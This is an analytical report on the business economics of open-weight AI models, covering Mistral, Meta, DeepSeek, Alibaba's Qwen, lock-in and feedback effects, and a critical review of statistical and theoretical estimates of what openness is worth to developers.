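Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, has tried most ways of earning money from open models. It released its early models, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone use, change and sell a model without paying. In February 2024 it kept its new flagship, Mistral Large, closed and sold access through its own API and Microsoft's cloud. That July it published the weights of Mistral Large 2 for research and other non-commercial uses, but required companies to buy a licence for commercial use. On Jamison and Yu's scale of licence openness, which runs from 0 to 1, a version of Mistral 7B scores 1 and a late-2024 version of Mistral Large scores 0.

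Mistral kept Medium 3 closed in May 2025, then released the larger Mistral Large 3 under Apache 2.0 in December. Until then it had mostly charged for its best models and given smaller ones away. With Large 3, it could no longer charge others for running one of its most capable models and had to rely more on services.

Mistral now sells models, computing power and finished products together, according to its *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, which announced a €3 billion funding round in September 2026 at a valuation above €21 billion. Customers can pay Mistral to train a model on their data, provide tools for building AI agents, or rent them chips. Mistral says it has more than 125 large companies as customers, including Airbus, ASML and HSBC. The announcement doesn't include revenue, so it doesn't show whether a typical customer pays thousands of euros or millions.

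Mistral attributes its success to companies and governments wanting AI they can control, without depending on one supplier's prices or plans. This makes economic sense. A bank that builds its systems around a closed model risks a price increase once switching has become expensive. If the weights are public, the bank can hire another host or run the model itself, so it may be more willing to sign. But the bank's ability to leave also limits what Mistral can charge it later.

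But Mistral could offer much of this control without publishing anything. It could install a closed model on the bank's own machines under a private contract that fixed the price and let the bank keep the weights if Mistral went out of business. The bank would be almost as safe, and its competitors would still have to pay for the model. Some European customers probably also choose Mistral because it is European, whatever its licences say. ASML led Mistral's previous funding round, so it has its own reasons to buy from the company.

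Mistral's sales records would help settle the matter if they show how many customers had used an open model before they first got in touch. This count would overstate the effect of free weights, because some of those customers would have found Mistral anyway. A better test would use the specialized models that Mistral makes for tasks such as reading documents and producing speech. Mistral could choose at random which models' weights to publish at launch and which to hold back for six months. The difference in business enquiries between the two groups would give an estimate of how many customers the free weights attract. The test would need quite a few launches, and it would miss customers who come because of Mistral's general reputation for openness.

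### Meta's share of hosting revenue and its forecasts

Meta has earned some money directly from Llama through agreements that give it a share of what certain hosts charge their customers. In July 2023, Zuckerberg told investors he did not expect this revenue to be large in the near term.

A rough calculation suggests he was right. Open models brought in $142,000 a week on OpenRouter, which had a 1% share of the market. If the rest of the market looked the same, hosts were earning about $740 million a year from open models in September 2025. If Llama accounted for a quarter of this and Meta received 10% of Llama's part, Meta's income would be about $18 million a year. The true figure could easily be several times larger or smaller, but even $180 million would be small compared with the tens of billions Meta expected to spend on AI.

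Far larger sums came to light in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a lawsuit in which authors accused Meta of training Llama on pirated books. The judge ordered the unsealing of some financial details from internal Meta documents that the plaintiffs' lawyers had cited. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Meta forecasts AI will rake in $460B to $1.4 trillion in revenues* lists them. Meta had at first set aside $200 million to license training data, half of it for books. In June 2024 it expected generative AI to produce more than $2 billion of revenue in 2025. It forecast that the total would be between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion by 2035.

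The long-range forecast covers Meta's revenue from generative AI in general, so it doesn't measure what Meta gains by publishing weights. That revenue can include advertising next to AI-generated posts, better tools for advertisers, and paid versions of Meta's assistant, and Meta could earn most of it with a closed model. The figures also don't subtract the cost of the data centers needed to earn the revenue, and much of the money would arrive years from now. The authors' lawyers had reason to pick the largest numbers they could find, since they wanted to show how much Meta stood to make from the books.

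Estimating the gain from openness with this forecast would require a second forecast in which Meta kept Llama closed. Without it, the estimate depends almost entirely on a guess about how much of the revenue is due to release. If the share is 0.1% of the low forecast and Meta keeps 30% of revenue as profit, the gain is about $140 million over the whole period. If the share is 5% of the high forecast, the gain at the same profit margin is $21 billion.

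### The sales a developer gives up

Publishing weights costs a developer money in two ways. Some customers move to other hosts or run the model themselves, and those who stay pay less because they could leave. The loss lasts until somebody else publishes an equally good model, since from then on even a closed model would face free competition. Roughly,

lost profit ≈ months of lead × (monthly profit if closed − monthly profit if open)

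Suppose a developer would earn $20 million a month from a closed model and $8 million from the same model with open weights, and rivals need four months to match it. Releasing the weights then costs $12 million a month for four months, or $48 million. Counting the loss over a full year would give $144 million, which is too high because rivals would have caught up by then. In practice the loss would fade gradually, because customers are slow to switch and some would stay with a closed developer after rivals matched its model.

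The lead varies widely between developers. By Nagle and Yue's measure, the best closed models were about 13 weeks ahead of open ones in early 2025. More recently, Weijin Research, cited by Tech Buzz China, estimated that DeepSeek-V4 was about seven months behind the leading Western models. These delays suggest roughly how long a leading closed developer can sell its model without competition from a comparable free one.

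DeepSeek's own lead, over other companies that publish weights, is probably much shorter. It released V4 in April 2026, and by mid-June another Chinese developer, Zhipu, had released GLM-5.2 under the same licence, with coding ability close to that of leading Western models.

The formula should use the lead a developer would have if it did not publish. The observed delays may be shorter than that lead, because each developer learns from what the others publish. Tech Buzz China notes that R1's techniques spread to dozens of laboratories. Keeping the weights closed might make the lead somewhat longer, but the difference may be small if the developer still describes its methods in a technical paper, as DeepSeek usually does.

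Another common mistake is to count everyone who uses the free weights as a lost customer. Tech Buzz China mentions a report that Microsoft was considering DeepSeek as a cheaper option in Copilot Cowork, its AI agent for businesses. The MIT licence would let Microsoft run the model on its own servers without paying DeepSeek. DeepSeek would lose a sale only if Microsoft would otherwise have paid for a closed version, perhaps one running on servers in China, which seems unlikely. The same is probably true of many foreign companies, so other hosts' revenue from DeepSeek's models overstates what DeepSeek gives up.

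The revenue of closed developers sets a rough ceiling on what a developer gives up by publishing its weights, since it cannot lose more than it would have earned by staying closed. According to press reports collected by 智东西, annualized revenue by August 2026 was above $65 billion at Anthropic and about $40 billion at OpenAI. This ceiling is far too high to be very useful for DeepSeek, because closing its weights would not give it a better model, more chips or the trust of American companies. A closed model of similar ability would be a better comparison, and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max may become one if Alibaba publishes the model's revenue.

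In the meantime, we can only try plausible figures. If closed weights would let DeepSeek earn 50% more than its current $1 billion a year, and its lead over other open developers is three months, each major open release costs it about $125 million in revenue. At one such release a year, that loss is within the range of $80 million to $320 million suggested earlier for the yearly profit from openness. DeepSeek could therefore gain or lose from openness on sales alone, and a buyer that looked only at sales might conclude that DeepSeek needed little or no payment to stop publishing.

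Anthropic would give up far more. Suppose that publishing its best model cost it a third of its sales for six months. At $65 billion a year, it would lose about $11 billion in revenue. The Information reported that Anthropic expected a gross margin of 63% for 2026, so it would lose nearly $7 billion in gross profit, and more if it had to cut prices to keep its other customers. OpenAI is in a similar position. Habibi (2025) found that developers are less likely to publish a model the further it is ahead of its rivals, which is consistent with this reasoning.

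Meta gave up very little revenue by publishing Llama, but it has more to lose now that it plans to charge for some uses. Mistral probably gives up little by releasing models that run on a laptop, since there are plenty of free alternatives, and more by releasing models that a bank or a manufacturer would pay to license.

DeepSeek's position is changing fastest. Its revenue in 2025 was about $7 million, so a 50% increase would have added less than $4 million. At its current rate of revenue, the same percentage increase would add $500 million a year, and outside shareholders will expect a return.

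## Outside developers: feedback, compatibility and lock-in

Most people who download a free model never pay its developer, but many do work that the developer might otherwise have paid for, such as fixing faults or writing software that runs the model faster. Others build products on the model and may become customers later. Jamison and Yu's estimate implies that developers are counting on later benefits, and these may be among them.

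A developer that releases its weights can copy outsiders' improvements into its next model. It can run its models more cheaply if toolmakers and chip companies adapt their products to them. It can also charge more for later models if customers are locked in, meaning they have built so much on the current model that leaving would be costly. Rivals can capture some of each of these benefits.

### Improvements the developer can reuse

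Outsiders who modify a model often upload the resulting derivative model to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Many derivatives contain no new idea. Some are quantized copies, which store each weight less precisely so the model fits on a smaller machine. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) describes a growing layer of organizations that quantize, fine-tune and repackage other developers' models. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), Hugging Face found 28,531 versions of Alibaba's Qwen models in GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers, and the Qwen team had published only 54 of them.

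These copies save Alibaba some work and bring Qwen to people who could not otherwise run it, but they don't make the next Qwen better. That requires outsiders to publish methods or data that Alibaba can use in training, and companies often have no reason to do so. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* notes that Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, fine-tuned its Composer model from a large Chinese open model. The usual permissive licences let a company like Cursor keep its changes secret. When outsiders do publish, closed developers can also read the results without sharing anything in return.

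A developer also loses some feedback when it releases a model's weights. A developer that sells access can see what customers ask for and where the model fails. When a bank runs DeepSeek's model on its own machines, DeepSeek learns nothing from that use unless the bank gets in touch. An estimate of the value of outside feedback should therefore subtract the value of the lost usage records.

Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, analyzes the choice between faster progress and immediate sales. In his model, a technology company owns some of the applications that could use a language model, and other firms own the rest. The company's language model is better than the best free one. If the company sells access, it collects fees from the other firms, but only its own work improves the model. If it releases the model, which it can't undo, it collects no fees, but everyone's work improves it:

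closed: next quality = q + ψK(own)

open: next quality = q + ψK(own) + φK(others)

Here q is the model's present quality, and K is the computing power that the company or the others devote to using it. ψ and φ are the rates at which this use improves the model. While the company keeps its model closed, firms that use the free alternative improve that alternative instead, so the company's lead may shrink.

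The company releases its model if its lead is small, because few firms would pay much for a slightly better product. Above a certain lead, it sells access. The choice also depends on how many applications the company owns. A company with few applications gains little from a better model and prefers to charge for access, while one that owns most applications makes most of the improvements itself and needs little help. Companies in between are the most likely to release. Habibi thinks even the largest technology companies are in this middle group. In his patent data, IBM had filed the most patent applications related to generating language, but they covered only 25% of the technical categories that appear in such filings. Microsoft's covered 12%.

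The model also predicts what these companies will lobby for. A company with a small lead gains if outsiders become better at improving free models, so it might pay to help them. A company with a large lead gains if they become worse at it, so it has a commercial reason to support restrictions on open models.

Habibi's records of 86 models fit the first prediction. A 10-point lead over the best open model on a 100-point general knowledge test was associated with a 10 to 11 percentage point lower chance of open release. Models from Google, Meta and Microsoft were 21 percentage points more likely to be open than those of other companies. This fits too, but these three companies also have large businesses that don't depend on selling access to models, so they may simply have had less to lose.

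The weak point is φ, which measures how much an hour of computing at another firm improves the AI model. Habibi's baseline sets φ equal to ψ, the improvement from an hour at the company that owns the AI model, but he warns against taking the numbers literally. If most firms keep their changes private, as the licences allow, φ is probably much lower than ψ. In Habibi's model, when φ is low enough, the company keeps even a slightly better AI model closed.

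### Research activity after LLaMA

Habibi also tested whether a release leads outsiders to do more work. Meta announced LLaMA on February 24, 2023, and offered it to researchers under a non-commercial licence. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, records each user's contributions, which are mainly code changes. Over 21 weeks, Habibi compared how often about 6,400 people who had worked on the code for papers about language models contributed with how often about 4,800 contributors to popular projects unrelated to AI did. He excluded Meta's employees.

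The estimated effect is the change in the researchers' activity minus the change in the comparison group's. The researchers contributed less in the first week, perhaps because they were trying out the new model. Their activity then rose for several weeks and levelled off. Habibi estimates an increase of 40% to 140%, depending on the method and period. These percentages partly reflect people who had done little before, since going from one contribution a week to three is a 200% increase. In absolute terms, the rise was about 0.8 contributions per person per week.

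LLaMA may not have caused all of this. The researchers' activity was already rising relative to the comparison group, and OpenAI released GPT-4 less than three weeks after LLaMA. Habibi adjusted for the earlier trend and ran the comparison on the days before GPT-4 came out, which gave a smaller but still clear increase. Neither check removes the effect of ChatGPT, which came out three months before LLaMA and might have sped up language model research anyway. Habibi had no data on which researchers used LLaMA, and he makes no strong claim about cause.

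Even if LLaMA caused the whole increase, the study doesn't measure what Meta gained from it. The rise in contributions to public code was clear only among academics, and Meta could use only some of what they published. As with savings on running costs, an outside improvement is worth only what Meta gains by having it before its own staff would have found it, and less if competitors also use it.

### Tools and chips that fit the model

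Toolmakers and chip companies cannot support every model equally well, so they start with widely used ones. Their work lowers the model developer's running costs if the developer uses the same tools and chips, and it gives the developer's customers more ways to run the model.

Chip companies often adapt open models to their hardware at their own expense. Nvidia and AMD each put more than 200 new models on Hugging Face in the first seven months of 2026, more than any other organization, according to Wallstreetcn's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*. Many were versions tuned to the companies' own chips. Most American open models with more than 100 billion parameters released in those months were adaptations of Chinese models, so Chinese developers got versions of their models fitted to American hardware without paying for them.

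A developer could estimate this gain from its own engineering costs. If fitting a model to a new chip takes ten engineers three months at $400,000 a year each, the work costs $1 million. The developer saves that sum only if it would otherwise have done the work itself, which it probably wouldn't have for a chip that few of its customers use.

Rivals benefit because tools rarely fit only one developer's models. The early Mistral and Qwen models were designed much like Llama, so software written for Llama needed few changes to run them. This compatibility helped Meta's suppliers become more efficient, as Zuckerberg had hoped, but it also made Llama easier to replace. An estimate that counts the benefits of both full compatibility and strong lock-in will therefore be too high.

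### When experience keeps a customer

A company that has used one model for a year knows where that model makes mistakes and has written instructions and tests for it. Much of this may be useless with another model. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, ask how open a developer should be when customers learn this way. The version described here is their November 2026 revision.

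Their economic model has an established developer, a customer that adapts the developer's AI model for a product, and an entrant with a competing AI model. In the first period, the established developer chooses a high or low fee and a level of openness, which can range from good documentation to downloadable weights and tools. The customer then decides how much to spend on adapting the AI model, and the public decides how much to use the product. The entrant arrives in the second period and charges the low fee. Both developers choose how open to be, and the customer picks an AI model and adapts it.

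The cost of reaching product quality Q is

first period: cQ₁² ÷ (1 + η₁)

second period, if the customer stays: cQ₂² ÷ [(1 + kQ₁)(1 + η₂)]

second period, if it switches: cQ₂² ÷ [(1 + η₁)(1 + η₂ₑ)]

where c sets the general level of costs, η₁ and η₂ are the established developer's openness in each period, and η₂ₑ is the entrant's. A better product gets more use, so Q₁ also measures how much experience the customer gains. The strength of learning, k, determines how far that experience lowers the cost of adapting the same developer's next model. First-period openness lowers the cost of switching because some of the published tools and settings also work with the entrant's model.

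In the second period, neither developer faces later competition, so both are fully open. They also charge the same low fee, so the customer compares only what it has learned with what the established developer has published. The customer stays with the established developer if kQ₁ is at least η₁.

The established developer chooses among three strategies. In Harvest, it charges the high fee and opens fully, which encourages use now, and accepts that the customer will leave. In Defend, it charges the high fee but opens only as far as it can without losing the customer. In Dominate, it charges the low fee, so the customer uses the model more and learns more. The developer can then be more open than in Defend and still keep the customer.

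One of the paper's illustrations sets the high fee at 2.5, the low fee at 0.5 and full openness at 1.5. Putting those values into the formulas gives the developer's total profit for different strengths of learning:

| k | Harvest | Defend | Dominate | Openness under the best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7.81 | 6.79 | 5.08 | 1.50 |
| 0.20 | 7.81 | 7.92 | 7.16 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 7.81 | 8.64 | 9.00 | 1.29 |

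When learning is weak, the developer chooses Harvest, because keeping the customer would mean publishing very little and losing too much first-period use. At 0.20, the customer's second-period fees are worth keeping, so the developer publishes much less. At 0.25, extra use creates enough experience to make up for a low fee, and the developer can publish much more without losing the customer.

With the same numbers, the payment a developer would need to stay closed depends on the agreement. At a k of 0.20, a developer that published nothing in the first period would lose about 1.3 of its 7.9 in profit. If it could never publish but the entrant could, it would lose the customer and about 4.8 in profit. If neither could ever publish, it would keep the customer but lose about 3.4. A developer that mainly fears losing customers to an open rival might therefore accept a smaller payment if the agreement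 also bound the rival. Meta has the opposite incentive because it buys other companies' models.

Experience with a developer's model keeps fewer customers if some of it is also useful with another model. Suppose half of it lowers the entrant's adaptation cost in the same way, again with k at 0.20. The most the developer can publish without losing the customer falls from 0.33 to 0.12, and Defend then earns only 7.11. Harvest is more profitable, so the developer opens fully and lets the customer go. When experience doesn't transfer, a government rule requiring full openness can do harm, because a developer that would have chosen Dominate can no longer keep the customer and raises its fee. Transferable experience can remove that harm.

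Xu and colleagues suggest an experiment that could measure both kinds of experience. Teams would first spend different amounts of time with the established model, then adapt both models to new tasks to a set standard of quality. If experienced teams needed 30% less work with the familiar model and 20% less with the other, most of their knowledge would have carried over to the other model.

The economic model fits open weights imperfectly because it assumes that only the developer sets the price of using its AI model. Once the weights are public, other hosts can undercut a high fee, so Harvest would earn much less. A customer can also stop buying from the developer but keep using the same AI model by moving to a cheaper host.

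### How Llama lost its lead

Llama is a good test of lock-in because so many developers once built on it. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that Meta's share of new derivatives on Hugging Face peaked at 44% in August 2024, lower than the share of more than 90% that Nathan Lambert gave Goldman that year. By February 2026 Meta's share was 11%, while Qwen's had risen from 1% to 69% in about two years. Qwen passed Llama in total downloads in September 2025, and by March 2026 it had 942 million to Llama's 476 million.

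Meta's share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter fell even faster, from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero a year later, though the data cover only the ten most-used open models each month. OpenRouter's customers may also switch models more readily than most. Mistral had already seen a similar decline. European developers' share of new derivatives fell from 58% in January 2024 to 4% in February 2026.

The theory assumes that competing models are about equally capable, so Llama's decline doesn't disprove it. Chinese open models had overtaken American ones on public rankings by the end of 2024, and Lambert and Brand think a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in use, because users of open models tend to pick the best one. For most new projects, experience with Llama evidently mattered less than having a better model.

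New derivatives mostly show which models people choose for new projects, and existing users may have stayed with Llama. Llama gained another 152 million downloads between September 2025 and March 2026, although Meta had released few new models. But someone still running an old Llama model owes Meta nothing and can keep using it indefinitely. Meta profits only if that person later buys something from the company.

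Switching between models has also become fairly easy. DeepSeek and many hosting companies accept requests in the format that OpenAI's API uses, so a programmer can often try another model by changing the model name and a web address. Replacing a fine-tuned model takes more work, because changes to Llama's weights can't be transferred to Qwen's. But Habibi notes that fine-tuning often uses only 10,000 to 100,000 examples and costs a small fraction of the original training. A company that kept its examples can reuse them. The remaining cost, mostly for testing the new model and rewriting instructions, could still be substantial for a hospital or a bank.

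In July 2026, a coalition of developers, cloud companies and open-source organizations said in a public letter that open weights help customers avoid lock-in. If they are right, a developer that releases its weights can't expect to profit much from lock-in.

A simple calculation gives a rough upper limit on the value of lock-in. If switching models would cost a company $60,000, and it chooses a model once a year, the developer can charge it at most $60,000 a year more than an equally good rival would. Suppose 1,000 companies have built on a free model and 50 of them pay for the developer's next one. Lock-in is then worth at most $3 million a year to the developer. The gain from releasing the weights is smaller, because some of the 50 would otherwise have bought the developer's closed model and been locked in to that.

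### What downloads and derivatives measure

Hugging Face recorded about 2.045 billion downloads of Qwen models between January and July 2026, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's, according to eWeek's *Alibaba’s Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google*. The same Hugging Face report, quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models. Qwen had 2.6 times as many derivatives as all of Meta's models and 4.7 times as many as Llama alone, which implies about 58,000 for Meta and 32,000 for Llama.

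Alibaba's own figures are higher, at more than 3 billion downloads and 300,000 derivatives. Its download figure includes other platforms, and Alibaba runs one, ModelScope. But TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* notes that Alibaba's derivative count is about twice what Hugging Face found. Qwen is well ahead on either set of numbers.

Download counts don't measure how many users a model has, or how many customers. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* explains that Hugging Face counts requests for certain files, and that its public totals include automated requests and repeat visits. A student whose test program fetches a small model every hour could add more than 700 downloads in a month, while a hosting company might download a large model once, copy it to thousands of chips and serve a million people.

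The totals are also weak evidence about frontier models. Among models whose size Hugging Face knows, those with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83% of downloads to date, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1%, Wallstreetcn reports. In February 2026, six small Qwen models had about as many downloads as all the models of six competing organizations, by Lambert and Brand's count. An agreement that barred only frontier releases would not affect most of these downloads.

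Derivative counts give a hobbyist's experiment the same weight as a model that a company uses every day. On Hugging Face, 85.6% of all models have had fewer than 200 downloads. Lambert and Brand leave out derivatives with five or fewer downloads and copies that only change the file format. This helps, but they still can't count the models that companies keep private, which may well be the best funded.

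The companies' finances don't track download and derivative counts either. DeepSeek has far fewer downloads than Qwen, yet its annualized revenue has reached $1 billion. Alibaba, whose models have the most downloads and derivatives, has said it wants to charge the heaviest users of its open models, according to TNW. It also kept Qwen4-Max closed.

Alibaba also sells cloud computing, so it could learn much more from its own sales records. Many companies publish derivatives under their own names, which would let Alibaba check how much those that built on Qwen spent on its cloud before and after they started. It could then compare them with similar companies that built on Llama or DeepSeek. If spending rose by $50,000 more per company in the Qwen group, and the group had 2,000 companies, the extra revenue would be $100 million. Part of that would still come from companies that chose Qwen because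 they already planned to use Alibaba's cloud.

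## A statistical estimate of what openness is worth to developers

Jamison and Yu, two researchers at the University of Florida, inferred what openness is worth to the companies that choose it. Because outsiders can't see a company's sales figures, the two used the public record of which models it released, on what terms, and how many people built on them.

The method is a form of revealed preference. A company can usually make a model slightly more open, for instance by loosening the licence or saying more about the training data. If it stops at some point, going further would presumably have cost it as much as it brought in, so an estimate of the cost of going further is also an estimate of the benefit. Any benefit the company doesn't get immediately must come later as continuation value, the profit it expects from future models because of what it does now.

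### How the study scores openness

The sample covers July 2023 to October 2025 and includes 95 open models trained by five companies: Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI. Jamison and Yu used derivatives on Hugging Face to count each model's adopters, the outside developers who built on it, each month. Models averaged 23 adopters a month, with a median of 8. The quality measure is an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, on a scale from 0 to 1. The median score was 0.169 and the maximum 0.575.

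The openness score is the average of six marks, each 0, 0.5 or 1. A model earns marks for published weights, a permissive licence, information about its training data, documentation of its architecture, ease of fine-tuning and ease of running. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, loses half a mark for its licence and half for its data, so it scores 0.833.

Every model in the sample gets the maximum score for the openness of its weights, so the study only compares released models with one another. It provides no direct evidence on what a company would gain or lose by not releasing its weights.

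The marks for fine-tuning and running a model partly measure its size. A model gets full marks for fine-tuning only if people can do it on consumer or research hardware, and loses half a mark if running it takes extreme hardware. DeepSeek's R1, which is very large, gets nothing for fine-tuning and 0.416 overall. Some of the scores also seem to be wrong. R1 gets half marks for its licence, although DeepSeek released it under the MIT licence, which should earn full marks. Mistral Large's six marks average 0.333, but the published table lists 0.416. Half a mark changes the overall score by 0.083, so such mistakes could matter.

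Adopters may also care less about licences than the score assumes. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, found that derivatives tend to carry more permissive licences than the models they come from. Some developers of derivatives apparently give little thought to the original terms.

### Openness and adoption

The first of the study's three equations predicts which open model people will build on. Each model has an attractiveness, D, and its share of the market is

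share of model j = exp(Dⱼ) ÷ [1 + exp(D₁) + exp(D₂) + …]

This is the logit formula, which economists often use for choices between products. The sum covers every model in the sample. The 1 represents people who choose none of them, including those who use closed models. Nobody knows how many such people there are, so Jamison and Yu assume that the market is 1.5 times the number of adopters, which means a third of the market chooses none of the models in the sample.

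A model's share divided by the outside share gives its odds of adoption, and D is the logarithm of those odds. The estimated equation is

D = 11.111q + 6.453O − 14.923qO − 0.129p + other terms

where q is quality, O is openness and p is the price of access. The other terms allow for the owner, the month, last month's adopters, and whether the owner trained the model to follow instructions.

The estimated effect of openness on D is 6.453 − 14.923q, where q is the model's quality. The effect is positive when quality is below about 0.43 and negative when it is above.

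| Quality of the model | Effect of openness on D | Change in the odds if openness rises by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.169 (median) | 3.93 | +48% |
| 0.43 | 0 | none |
| 0.575 (maximum) | −2.13 | −19% |

If a model of median quality had 1% of the market, the extra openness would raise its share to about 1.5%. The same estimate implies that the best model in the sample would lose about a fifth of its adopters by becoming more open, which is hard to believe. A permissive licence or a better technical report may not attract many people to a model they can't afford to run, but it shouldn't put them off.

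Jamison and Yu tentatively suggest that strong models need expensive hardware, so people use them through hosting companies and gain less from being able to change them. The result may also reflect the equation's omission of model size. Small models tend to score higher on openness, partly because of how openness is scored. Qwen3-8B, for example, scores 0.916, while the much larger Qwen2.5-72B scores 0.833. Small models also attract more derivatives because they are cheap to fine-tune. Size therefore probably accounts for some of the apparent effect of openness.

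The same equation implies, oddly, that among the more open models, better ones are less likely to be adopted. The effect of quality on D is 11.111 − 14.923O, which is negative when the openness score O is above 0.745, as it is in more than half of the observations. At the median openness of 0.867, a model whose quality score is 0.1 higher has 17% lower odds of adoption. This conflicts with Lambert and Brand's view that users of open models tend to pick the best one. It also undermines the study's explanation of why openness benefits developers in the long run, which is that better models attract more adopters.

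Applying the turning point of 0.43 to current models requires checking which version of the quality index their scores come from, because Artificial Analysis evidently made the index harder between January and September 2026. Lambert and Brand give the best Chinese open model a score of 68.4 out of 100 in January. By September, GLM-5.3, a newer and probably stronger Chinese model, scored only 48.6 in Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*.

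### Whether adopters improve the next model

The second equation predicts the quality of an owner's next model from the quality of its present one:

next quality = 0.5137q + 0.0005E + 0.0335 ln(size) + owner's effect + chance

Here E is the number of outside developers who built on the current model, and size is the number of parameters in the next one. Having a hundred more of these developers is associated with an increase of 0.05 in the next model's quality, which is large compared with the median quality of 0.169.

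The estimate comes from 62 pairs of successive models. Its standard error is 0.0002, and with at most five owners to compare, the 95% interval runs from slightly below zero to about 0.001. Outside developers might contribute anywhere from nothing to twice as much as the estimate suggests.

Even the sign of the learning estimate may be misleading, because the learning equation doesn't control for the date. The number of people building on open models and the quality of new models both rose quickly between 2023 and 2025, so the two would be correlated even if no owner had learned anything from its adopters. The adoption equation controls for the month, so this problem affects only the learning estimate.

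A comparison with model size suggests that 0.0005 per adopter is too high. Doubling a model's parameters raises its predicted quality by 0.023, the same as adding 46 adopters. If training the larger model cost an extra $5 million, each adopter would save the owner more than $100,000. A few outside projects may be worth that much to Meta or Alibaba, but the typical derivative surely isn't.

The estimate also can't hold for large numbers of adopters. It implies that 2,000 adopters would raise quality by 1.0, the full length of the scale, and Qwen alone has well over 100,000 derivatives.

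Owners may have little time to learn from any one model. According to Hugging Face (2026), activity around an open model lasts about six weeks on average, while Jamison and Yu think major generations arrive every six to nine months. Early feedback can still be useful, but most of the people who gave it will have moved on before the next model appears.

### Working back from the owner's choice

The third equation describes how an owner decides how open to be. At the level it chooses, the cost of slightly more openness should equal the value of the extra adopters, now and later:

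κO = φX + ν(0.0005δq′X)

X is the number of extra adopters per unit of openness, which comes from the adoption equation:

X = N(1 − s)(6.453 − 14.923q)

where N is the model's present number of adopters and s is its share of the market. The cost parameter κ determines how quickly the cost of openness rises. φ is the immediate value of one adopter, such as the profit from selling it hosting. The last term is the continuation value. Each extra adopter improves the next model by 0.0005, ν sets the value of that improvement, and δ discounts it because it comes later. The term also includes q′, the quality of the next model, because Jamison and Yu assume that a small improvement is worth more to a good model than to a poor one.

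The full version adds a cost of openness for models close to the frontier, because their owners could earn more by selling access. Habibi's theory also predicts that these owners will be less open. The estimated extra cost was near zero, probably because the adoption equation already makes openness less useful for developers of strong models.

Nobody can observe κ, φ or ν directly. Jamison and Yu first assumed that an adopter was immediately worth 2.5 units, then found the cost, κ, that would best explain the observed openness scores if owners cared only about immediate returns. It was 105.41. They then held κ at that value and used 324 observations to find the best-fitting φ and ν. They estimated φ at 0.0303 (standard error 0.0163) and ν at 1,724.1 (standard error 209.3).

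The two estimates are in different units, but the equation makes them comparable. If the next model's quality is 0.25 (about the sample average) and δ is 0.95 (as in the paper's simulations), an adopter is worth 0.03 units now and about 0.2 later. Continuation value is then roughly seven-eighths of the estimated return to openness.

The following calculation is the basis for the finding that immediate benefits cover less than half of the immediate cost. For a model of median quality with average openness and the average 23 adopters a month, another 0.1 of openness costs the owner about 8 units and attracts roughly 8.5 more adopters. The immediate benefit from those adopters is about 0.26 units, or about 3% of the cost.

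But the later benefit in this example is only about 1.7 units, so the immediate and later benefits together cover a quarter of the cost, when under the equation they should cover all of it. Either the study overestimates the cost, or owners get something from openness that doesn't depend on the number of adopters. That could be help with recruiting or political goodwill, neither of which the study includes. The study's numbers are consistent with the finding that immediate returns are too small to explain openness, but also with the conclusion that its later returns are too small.

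### How much depends on the assumptions

The two steps of the calculation contradict each other. The first step estimates the cost by assuming that an adopter is immediately worth 2.5 units and that later returns don't matter. In the second step, an adopter's immediate value comes out at about an eightieth of that, and later returns matter most. Ideally, one would put the new value back into the first step and repeat the calculation until the two steps agreed, but Jamison and Yu found this procedure numerically unstable.

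They also tried other starting values. Assuming 5 units instead of 2.5 doubles the cost and both returns, while assuming 1 unit reduces κ to 0.00155. The absolute numbers therefore have no meaning on their own and can't be read as dollars. The ratio of later to immediate returns changes less. In the example above, it is about seven with a starting value of 2.5 or 5, and about six with a starting value of 1.

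The balance doesn't depend on how much outside developers really contribute, so its steadiness is less reassuring than it looks. If each adopter improved the next model by 0.00005 instead of 0.0005, the best-fitting ν would be ten times as large and the estimated later return would stay the same. The second step shows only that openness scores follow extra adoption multiplied by the quality of the next model more closely than they follow extra adoption alone. Learning from adopters could produce that pattern, but so could other things that make companies with improving models more open, such as a larger budget for writing documentation.

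Jamison and Yu also tested their method on simulated data. They generated choices for 100 imaginary companies over 50 periods, using known values of φ and ν, and repeated this 100 times. The method produced estimates of 2.498 for φ, which was set at 2.5, and 50,011 for ν, which was set at 50,000. This is a good check on the mathematics, but the imaginary companies followed the study's equations exactly and had known costs. Real companies may choose a licence for quite different reasons.

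The standard errors are another weak point. Jamison and Yu rightly treat each owner as one group when they calculate the uncertainty, because models from the same owner have a lot in common. But the usual formula needs many groups to be reliable, and with only five it tends to make estimates look more precise than they are. A change of strategy at Meta or Alibaba could also shift the results considerably.

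The choice of sample probably makes openness look more profitable than it is for developers in general. Anthropic doesn't appear, and OpenAI appears only with its open models. Companies that expected to lose by releasing their models mostly kept them closed, so they are missing from the data. Jamison and Yu acknowledge that they study competition only among open models.

### Differences between owners

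Jamison and Yu also estimated the immediate value of an adopter separately for four of the owners, assuming the same ν for all of them.

| Owner | Immediate value of an adopter | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.62 | 0.42 to 0.89 |
| DeepSeek | 0.38 | −0.19 to 1.70 |
| Meta | 0.07 | −0.03 to 0.22 |
| Mistral | 0.03 | −0.04 to 0.13 |

Only Qwen shows a clear immediate return. This is plausible, since Alibaba can sell cloud services to people who build on its models, while Meta sold very little to Llama's adopters in this period. Mistral's lack of a clear return is more surprising, because it needs paying customers. The interval for DeepSeek is so wide that its immediate return could be zero, or more than twice Qwen's.

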